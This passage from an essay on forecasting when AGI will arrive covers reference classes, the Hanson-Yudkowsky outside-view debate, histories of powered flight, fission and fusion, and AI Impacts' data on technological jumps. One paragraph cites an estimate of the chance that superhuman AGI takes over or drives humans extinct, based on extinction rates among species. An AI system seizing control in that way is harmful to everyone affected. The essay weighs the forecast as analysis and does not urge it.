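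Robin Hanson uses the same two revolutions as Davidson but gets a more dramatic forecast. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he treats economic history as a series of modes, each with a fairly steady growth rate. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each mode multiplied total output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before a much faster one replaced it.

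At 15 years per doubling, eight doublings take 120 years. Hanson concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode could begin within the next century. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. After a similar increase now, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The growth record doesn't show what would cause this, but machines that can replace human workers are an obvious candidate. Hanson has written most about emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains.

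The comparison is attractive because it includes the largest economic changes on record, which a forecast based on the last two centuries leaves out. But it rests on two transitions and very rough estimates of prehistoric output, and Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials also fitted the data well. A reviewer of *Taboo “Outside View”* thought calling Hanson's model an outside view overstated the strength of its reasoning.

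The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. A normal technology, in their sense, can transform society, as electricity did, but its effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages, and expect the spread to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years after the motors became available, because the gains came from redesigning the building and the work around the new source of power.

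Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI unusually quickly. Firms might also need to reorganise less around a system that could do a whole job than they did around electric motors. Later that year, writers from both sides agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Electricity therefore seems a reasonable comparison for the AI that firms are installing now. It is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because a technology can be invented quickly and still spread slowly through the economy.

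Others compare AGI with the arrival of a new intelligent species. Technologies have always been tools that people operate, whereas AGI could pursue goals and invent things itself, and humans are the closest precedent for that. The comparison is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because human-level intelligence evolved only once in hundreds of millions of years of animal life, through a process that wasn't directed toward it. The comparison is more relevant to what might happen after AGI arrives.

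In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used this class and several others to estimate the harm that superhuman AGI might do within 50 years. His estimates of the share of other species that new intelligent species drive extinct ran from zero to 67 percent, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent, or 0.5 percent using a geometric mean. For recognised threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, the weighted average was 0.005 percent. His choice of class changed the answer more than a thousandfold, and his choice of average changed it thirteenfold within a single class. He found that the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

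These comparisons disagree less than they first appear to, because they address different questions. Hanson's is about when the next economic transformation will come and how fast it will be, Narayanan and Kapoor's is about the delay between an invention and its effects, and the species comparison is about how a new intelligence affects everyone else. A person could believe that AGI is a century away, that the systems before it will be adopted slowly, and that it will be very dangerous once it exists. Neither the slow spread of electricity nor the extinction of the mammoth is evidence of how soon AGI will be built.

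### When a case differs from every member of the class

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about advanced AI, debated these comparisons with Hanson in 2008. Hanson had argued in *The Outside View of the Singularity* that most writers on a coming transformation imagine in detail how it might happen, and that people forget how quickly errors build up in such reasoning. He proposed starting with the earlier transitions instead.

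In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that a pattern can be expected to continue only while its causes stay the same. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. Someone who extends the trend past the arrival of superhuman machine engineers assumes that the pace would stay the same even though one of its likely causes had changed. The trend's long record doesn't support this assumption, because human engineers produced all of it.

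He accepted that the outside view works for student essays and similar projects, because next month's essay comes from much the same process as last month's. For AGI, he recommended reasoning about causes and drawing only rough, qualitative conclusions. A later edit to *Taboo "Outside View"* credits him with the point that people often call an analogy a reference class, when a real reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. By that standard, comparing AGI with foraging, farming and industry is an analogy.

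In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky also objected to people who pick a reference class, declare that the outside view settles the question, and treat any causal argument as a sign of bias. Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should be only the start of a discussion, though he thinks many criticisms of the outside view are weak.

Hanson replied that people exempt their own case far too readily. Kahneman's curriculum team heard how long other teams had taken, and carried on as before. Any of them could have accurately listed ways in which their project was unusual, because every project is unusual in some way. Hanson also asked how anyone could check a causal theory about something that had never happened. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he argued for relying on ideas that have already worked on familiar cases. There is little reason to trust a theory that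 was invented for AGI and has never predicted anything else.

Yudkowsky seems right that the outside view has a limit, and Hanson seems right that people can't be trusted to judge for themselves when they have reached it. Anyone who claims an exception should therefore name the cause that has changed and show that it produced the base rate. "AGI would be more important than other inventions" fails this test, because importance didn't determine how long the other inventions took. "Machines will do most of the research" is a better candidate, because the supply of researchers plausibly did determine how long they took. But machines would have to do this research before AGI exists to make it arrive sooner.

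Showing that the old base rate doesn't apply to AGI wouldn't establish when AGI will arrive. The true probability could be higher or lower than the base rate, and anyone who rejects the base rate still has to argue for one or the other. Yudkowsky's method yields only qualitative conclusions, so it can't easily justify a confident forecast that AGI will arrive within ten years.

### What makes a class worth using

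Critics of the outside view sometimes say that it ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side arguing from the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others. There are several ways to judge a class's plausibility, and the classes proposed for AGI do badly on most of them.

| Reference class | Past cases | Why they are in the class | Likeness to AGI |
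|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious scientific goals | 11 | They succeeded | Deliberate research |
| Transformative technologies | 2 | They had huge effects | Size of effect |
| Technologies now being pursued | About 10, unfinished | Fields are working on them | Deliberate research |
| Mathematical conjectures | Many | They were notable | Perhaps a key insight |
| Growth modes | 2 transitions | Growth sped up | Size of effect |
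| General-purpose technologies | A handful | They spread widely | Adoption by people and firms |
| New intelligent species | 1 close case | It came to dominate | General intelligence |

The number of cases limits how precise a base rate can be, which is a much bigger problem for Davidson's two transformations than for Flyvbjerg's 172 roads. If transformations arrive at random, at a steady rate for a given amount of technological progress, then observing two gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 6.3 for the true average over the same period. Using those averages instead of two in Davidson's calculation widens his range for 1957 from between 1/40 and 1/130 to between 1/13 and about 1/730.

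A class can also mislead because of how its members were chosen. Ambitious projects will seem to succeed if the examples are famous achievements, and to fail if they are ancient dreams. If Davidson's list of 11 successes also included 11 comparable goals that nobody had reached, only half of the projects would have finished, and the median could no longer be 75 years. Seymour Fox's recollection was useful to Kahneman because it included the 40 percent of teams that never finished. A good class for AGI would start with a list of what scientific fields were trying to do at some past date, whether or not they succeeded.

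The cases in a reference class should also share the causes of the outcome being forecast. Road projects overrun because planners are optimistic and promoters want approval, and both will be true of the next road. The agricultural and industrial revolutions had enormous effects, but nobody set out to bring them about, so the time they took is weak evidence of how long a deliberate effort needs. This supports Davidson's decision to give most weight to the goals of scientific fields, even though the cases in two of his other classes are easier to count.

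Finally, forecasters should fix the class before knowing what answer it gives. Otherwise they can keep looking until a class gives the answer they already expected. Davidson acknowledges that he doesn't meet this standard. He sometimes limits the inputs based on what probability of AGI seems reasonable to him, then adjusts until both the inputs and the result look sensible. That may be a good way to form a considered opinion, but it means the result can't serve as an independent check on his intuition.

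Nobody can fully meet the standard for AGI, since anyone who chooses a class today already knows roughly which classes favour an early date. A forecaster can still publish the classes and their weights before doing the calculation, and report the results for the classes they rejected. Readers can then see, as Freitas-Groff recommends, which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Davidson's most optimistic reading of his favourite class gives only a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with calendar years as trials and a start in 1956. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by then must be relying on something else, such as a different class or evidence about AI itself.

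## Why do technologies appear suddenly after long periods of not existing?

A technology can appear suddenly even when everything that goes into it improves gradually, because at any given time it either exists or doesn't. Someone who noted each year whether anyone had flown a powered aeroplane would have written "no" up to 1902 and "yes" in 1903. Wings, engines and methods of control improved a great deal over the preceding decades, but the notes wouldn't have shown it. The same kind of record for AGI would have read "no" every year since 1956. How much a forecaster can learn from that record depends on what happens before a technology first exists.

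### How gradual progress ends in a sudden arrival

A technology can seem to appear suddenly because it may be useless for a task until it reaches some level of performance, however steadily it improves. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, although aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that an aeroplane's speed made no difference on that route until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first machine could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could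 make the trip.

Other devices can't work until one missing component becomes available. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a design for a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs came across his patent when it filed its own in 1948, as Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). A device missing one essential part doesn't work, so a list of working devices can't distinguish it from a device missing every part.

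Sometimes a technology depends on a phenomenon that nobody has discovered yet. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within about three months doctors were using them to examine broken bones. Nobody would have predicted this from the earlier history of medicine.

An invention can also arrive because someone decides to pay for it. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. It took eight years to get another one working, and the delay seems to have been mostly due to lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field appears to have led all five attempts, spending his own money and forming new companies when others lost interest. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the cable forward by years.

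These mechanisms give forecasters very different amounts of warning. Anyone could have compared the range of aeroplanes with the width of the Atlantic, and a large project usually shows up in a budget. A missing component is harder to judge, because the forecaster has to know that nothing else is missing, and an undiscovered phenomenon gives no warning.

### Powered flight

People had wanted to fly since antiquity, but no one had usefully divided the problem until 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley proposed a machine with separate means of lift, propulsion and control. One of his gliders carried a man across a Yorkshire valley in 1853. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, steering by shifting his weight, and published tables of the lift that curved wings produce. He died in 1896 after losing control of a glider.

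By then other experimenters had engines powerful enough to lift a machine off the ground. Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine rose off its test rails in 1894. Two years later Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model about a kilometre. Neither man had a good way for a pilot to control a machine in the air.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, worked on control first and tested it on gliders. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Engineers at the time used this formula:

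lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient.

The lift coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air, and k relates the speed of the air to its pressure. The accepted value of k, from the eighteenth century, was 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights' measurements gave about 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by about half. The shape of their wings accounted for much of the remaining shortfall in lift.

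To find better wing shapes, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested up to 200 small model wings in it late in 1901. The results led them to longer, narrower wings. Their 1902 glider produced the lift they expected, and after they made its rudder movable, the pilot could control it in all three directions. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it that autumn.

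The Wright brothers still needed propellers, which they designed from their wind-tunnel data, and an engine. They calculated that the engine had to produce 8 horsepower and weigh no more than 200 pounds, or about 0.066 kilowatts per kilogram. The engine in Karl Benz's 1886 motor car had produced less than a tenth as much power per kilogram. No manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. It produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or 0.11 kilowatts per kilogram. They made four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

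Langley's engine had more than three times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, and he had $50,000 from the War Department. His piloted machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Both teams had enough power to fly, but Langley's extra power could not make up for an airframe he had never tested at full size with a pilot.

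The date of arrival also depends on what counts as an aeroplane. The magazine American Heritage dates the first practical one to October 1905, when the Wright brothers' third machine could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. The brothers then stopped flying until 1908, when most of the public first learned what they could do.

### From fission to the bomb

Nuclear weapons have no comparable history of failed attempts, because they depend on a process that nobody knew about until December 1938. That month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between atoms.

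One split nucleus is useless as a source of power. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found that fission also releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Whether this chain reaction continues depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes (unrelated to the k in the lift formula). The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

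Enrico Fermi and his colleagues measured k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, by stacking uranium and graphite in experimental piles. The materials in a pile they built in 1941 would have given a k of only 0.87, however large the pile. At that value, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a millionth of its size within a hundred generations. With purer materials and a better arrangement, their pile at the University of Chicago reached a k of about 1.0006 on 2 December 1942. This 15 percent increase was enough for the reaction to sustain itself, which made the pile the first nuclear reactor.

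The Chicago pile contained nearly 400 tonnes of graphite and uranium and ran that day at half a watt. A bomb needed a much faster reaction in a mass small enough for an aircraft to carry. That required either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which engineers had to produce in reactors. The American government paid for both approaches at once through the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

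Grace lists possible reasons the jump in explosive power was so large: fission was a new phenomenon, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and spending rose sharply. She adds that physicists understood the possibility late, when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. The bomb therefore arrived about as fast as a government could build the factories. A forecaster in 1937 who counted the years without an atomic bomb would have learned almost nothing, because hardly any of those years contained an attempt that could have worked.

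### When several people invent the same thing

The two histories suggest that an invention becomes possible once its prerequisites are in place, and that someone then soon makes it. If so, people working separately should often make the same invention at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. They also thought, however, that nobody could know it in advance.

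The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries come after knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. Better counts give low rates for ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to their current project, which implies a rate of about 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. A study of structural biology found that more than one team had worked out the same protein structure in 2.9 percent of cases. For American patents, disputes between rival inventors suggest a rate of about 0.02 percent.

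Potter looked instead at about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that more than one inventor had worked on the idea for 105 of them, and that 72 had several successes or near-successes. For example, people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. He counted an attempt only if its basic idea could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copies, though he admits that independence is often hard to establish.

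These results probably differ because the problems differ in importance. Many people work on a problem that everyone wants to solve, while few work on the structure of a particular protein. AGI is clearly an important problem, so Potter's figures are more relevant to it. They make it unlikely that AGI depends on one irreplaceable person, and they suggest that someone will build it soon after the prerequisites exist. But they don't help anyone tell beforehand whether the prerequisites are complete.

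### A model with five components

A small model shows how prerequisites affect the hazard rate. Suppose that a technology needs five components, each of which arrives independently at a constant rate of 2 percent a year, and that it exists as soon as all five do. These numbers are invented for illustration. The probability that a given component has arrived after t years is

F = 1 − e^(−0.02t),

and the probability that the technology exists is F⁵. It can arrive only when four components are in place and the fifth turns up. The hazard rate is therefore 2 percent multiplied by the probability that exactly one component is missing, given that the technology doesn't exist yet.

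| Years of effort | Technology still absent | Only one component missing, if still absent | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.98% | 0.4% | 0.009% |
| 30 | 98% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 50 | 90% | 33% | 0.65% |
| 70 | 76% | 52% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 52% | 73% | 1.5% |

The hazard rate rises more than a hundredfold between years 10 and 70, but in 76 percent of cases the technology still doesn't exist in year 70. In those cases, an average of about 3.4 of the five components have arrived, though someone who saw only seventy years of failure might conclude that nothing had changed.

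In Davidson's model, the hazard rate falls after every failure because the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is and treats each failure as evidence that it is harder. In the five-component model, the forecaster already knows the difficulty exactly and learns nothing about it from failure, so time only brings more components.

Real forecasters are somewhere in between. Suppose someone accepts the model but initially gives even odds that one of the components is impossible. The hazard rate then rises to about 0.5 percent around year 90 and falls to less than 0.2 percent by year 200, because the longer the technology fails to appear, the more likely it seems that the component is impossible. The hazard rate can therefore rise for a while during a long absence, but it can't rise indefinitely unless the forecaster is sure that the technology is possible.

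Even the optimistic version gives little reason to expect an arrival soon. The hazard rate never exceeds 2 percent, and even when only one component is missing, the average wait is 50 years. To justify a forecast of a few years, someone would have to argue that the last component is arriving much faster than the others did.

### What the experts said shortly before

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people close to a field often don't notice when the last component is about to arrive. His title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted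 only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects that people will always be able to explain away the signs of AGI, as they can with smoke under a door.

He supports this with three remarks by scientists, and they need some correction.

Yudkowsky reports that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The remark followed that year's disappointing glider trials, a few months before wind-tunnel tests showed what had gone wrong. Wilbur told this story himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, but the biography that Orville authorised gives the figure as a thousand years.

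According to newspaper reports, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, used the word "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Yudkowsky applies it to energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until five years later. Rutherford was talking about getting power by bombarding atoms with particles, as physicists then did, and he was right that this method used far more energy than it produced. But he was wrong to speak as if nobody would find another method.

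Yudkowsky also writes that Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten percent. Fission had only recently been discovered, and no one had yet shown that it released enough neutrons, so ten percent was a sensible answer. Yudkowsky mentions a later remark by Fermi that nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he didn't keep the citation.

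Of the three, only Wright clearly predicted a long wait for something that was two years away. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend entirely on these examples. He thinks people usually say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels much the same two years beforehand as it does fifty years beforehand. If experts say it equally often in both situations, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. He concedes that people also called flight decades away when it really was decades away.

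He adds that when a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. By late 1942 Fermi knew that the pile would soon work, but most of the world first heard of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Experts also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is to solve with current tools, although better tools may make it much easier within a few years.

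Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were confident AI couldn't manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One chose high scores on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then getting 50 to 60 percent right, and the panellist didn't expect them to reach 80 or 90 percent in that time. The forecast held, but only barely, since systems passed 90 percent in 2019. The panel's hesitation suggests that it had no detailed model behind its confidence about AGI. But someone can reasonably be confident that AGI is far off without knowing what AI will achieve in the next two years.

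Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, multiplied the speed at which a weapon could cross an ocean, and Grace argues that people following rocket development could have predicted this. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots or more, and rocket speeds were rising towards that figure faster than aeroplane speeds. Fermi could similarly tell from his measurements of k how close he was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. In both cases the forecaster could measure progress towards a threshold fixed by physics, but nobody has established a comparable threshold for AGI.

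### Goals that did not arrive

Flight and nuclear weapons are famous because they succeeded. Such examples, like Davidson's list of 11 successes, omit the goals that people have pursued for just as long without reaching them. No one has yet developed a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, or a treatment that stops ageing.

Fusion power is the closest counterexample, because it began with nearly every advantage that fission had. Physicists understood in the 1930s that fusion powers the stars, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Governments then funded decades of research.

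Fusion research did make progress. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from it. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid, and a plant using this method would also have to repeat the process several times a second, produce its own tritium fuel and sell electricity at a competitive price.

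An observer in 1955 who thought that fusion lacked only one component would have been badly wrong, and steady progress towards one threshold didn't show how many others remained. "Fifty years away" would have been too optimistic for fusion in 1955 and was far too pessimistic for flight in 1901. Yudkowsky's argument explains why the phrase is poor evidence in both cases, but it can't show whether AGI is more like fusion or flight.

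Some inventions also arrive long after they become feasible. Karl von Drais built a steerable two-wheeler in 1817 that riders pushed along with their feet, but bicycles with pedals became popular only in the 1860s. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but Howard Florey's team at Oxford did not show that it could cure infected mice until 1940. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. In his Cold War example of how long this can last, a Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

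An invention needs both its prerequisites and someone trying to build it, so the absence of a neglected invention is weak evidence about whether it is feasible. The absence of AGI is somewhat stronger evidence, because a field has been trying to build it for seventy years, recently with a great deal of money. This suggests that each attempt lacked at least one component, but it does not show how many.

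## How often has technological progress jumped?

Jumps in performance don't always happen when a new technology arrives. The first aeroplane flew in 1903, but aeroplanes didn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. The arrival of penicillin is famous, but progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis didn't jump when doctors began using it. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest bridge span in 1931, thousands of years after people built the first bridges.

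Many AGI forecasts extrapolate a trend in AI performance. If technologies often jump decades ahead of trend, AGI could arrive long before the forecast dates.

### Turning a jump into years

The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace, Kokotajlo and others kept expanding until 2020. They gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, through questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a public bounty. Discover Magazine reported that the bounty paid $50 to $500 for an example. The researchers then looked for historical data on anything each technology might have affected. They skipped measures that would jump for dull reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (Grace's article on the results says 37 at the start and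 38 at the end.)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they converted a jump, which they call a discontinuity, into years. They judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential and worked out its yearly rate. For a linear trend, the size of the jump is then:

(new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years since the last value.

The fastest liner crossed the Atlantic at about 11 knots in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, a gain of roughly 0.22 knots a year. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots when they flew across in 1919. At the liners' rate of progress, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Subtracting the ten years or so that passed gives a jump of 351 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a sudden return to the old trend after a century of stagnation doesn't count as a jump.

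AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. This test is subjective, but it excludes many jumps. For example, argon flashes in 1943 were worth about a thousand years of progress in the brightness of artificial light, but they didn't count as robust because there were too few earlier records to establish a trend.

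### Ten events worth a century

Ten events passed both tests. The last column below shows the size of each jump, recalculated from the project's data assuming that earlier progress was exponential. AI Impacts made that assumption for only three of the ten.

| Event | Trend | Years, as AI Impacts measured them | Years, if earlier progress was exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 | 8,500 |
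| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 10 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 60 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 130 | 55 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 | 7,000 |
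| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Crossing speed for weapons | 500 | 30 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 35 |

Five of the ten fall to 60 years or less in the last column, and the 1919 flight is almost exactly at the threshold. The last column shows that the existence of a jump is much more certain than its size in years. It isn't a correction, because AI Impacts chose whichever shape seemed to fit each series better. Other curves can reduce the numbers further. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships roughly followed a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

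The ten events caused 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. Some events count more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14, because the researchers tracked three records for tall structures that were identical in ancient Egypt. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump if smaller and less certain ones are included.

On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1 percent of years, which would mean roughly a 10 percent chance per century. These jumps were so big that they made up about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure estimates the chance of a jump next year. But if AGI corresponds to some level of performance on a trend, the 14 percent figure is a better guide to the chance that AI reaches that level in a jump.

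Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. Builders can sometimes push one feature far ahead by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it carried a small payload and could barely hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

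Liner speeds, by contrast, rose steadily while shipping companies competed for the record. AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps happen in measures that get less attention. AI companies compete fiercely on performance, so by this reasoning their progress should be smoother. But Grace still lists the idea as something to test.

### How a smooth trend breaks a record

The 1919 jump was so large because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they had the range to cross the ocean. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first machine could have crossed at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for liners. By 1919 that lead had grown to 351 years. Yet the aeroplane speed record rose fairly smoothly. Between 1903 and 1976 it had one jump of more than ten years, when the Fairey Delta 2 gained 19 years on the trend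 in 1956.

The intercontinental missile was also a jump in speed over the aeroplane, and physics almost guaranteed it. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a coasting missile can travel at most v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* applies this to the first missile that could cross the Atlantic. To avoid a jump of more than a century's progress on the straight-line trend, the missile would have had to travel horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, but at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The actual missile probably travelled at about 10,000 knots.

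So steady progress produces a jump in a record when a new technology improves faster than the old one but can't compete until it is already better. Such a jump is foreseeable, but not by extrapolating the existing record alone. AI could follow the same pattern if it tends to do tasks very fast as soon as it can do them at all. Grace mentions this as a persistent idea, but says a brief earlier investigation by her group was somewhat at odds with it.

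### Faster progress afterwards

A jump may also be the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterwards.

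Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it probably comes from the method. AI Impacts usually waits until the third point on a steeper curve before treating it as a new trend. Until then, it compares the new points with the old, slower rate, which makes them look like jumps. There are also clear exceptions. The Egyptians followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years after that. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

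Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat a jump in AI as a one-off gain after which the old rate resumes.

### Image recognition and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images. Every other entry since the competition began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled three years of progress if measured by the error rate, four if measured by its logarithm, and six if measured by its reciprocal.

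This is weak evidence that deep learning arrived smoothly. The earlier trend covered only two years, and errors had been falling by more than two percentage points a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would have required AlexNet to make almost no errors. The ten-year standard suits slow trends with long histories but can miss a sudden change in a new, fast-moving field.

The record for chess is much longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings that a Swedish association gave to the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The biggest departure from a steady rise was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That year the association began testing some programs on faster computers, and a much stronger program also appeared. Ratings rose steadily through 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that headlines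 treated as a sudden turning point.

Both series end before the large language models of the 2020s, and two trends are too few to show whether AI jumps less than other technologies.

### What a less biased sample shows

Because AI Impacts searched for jumps and paid people to suggest them, its researchers treat 32 percent as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump. To get closer to a real base rate, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The editors probably compiled the list without jumps in mind. Sempere read a little about each technology and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't.

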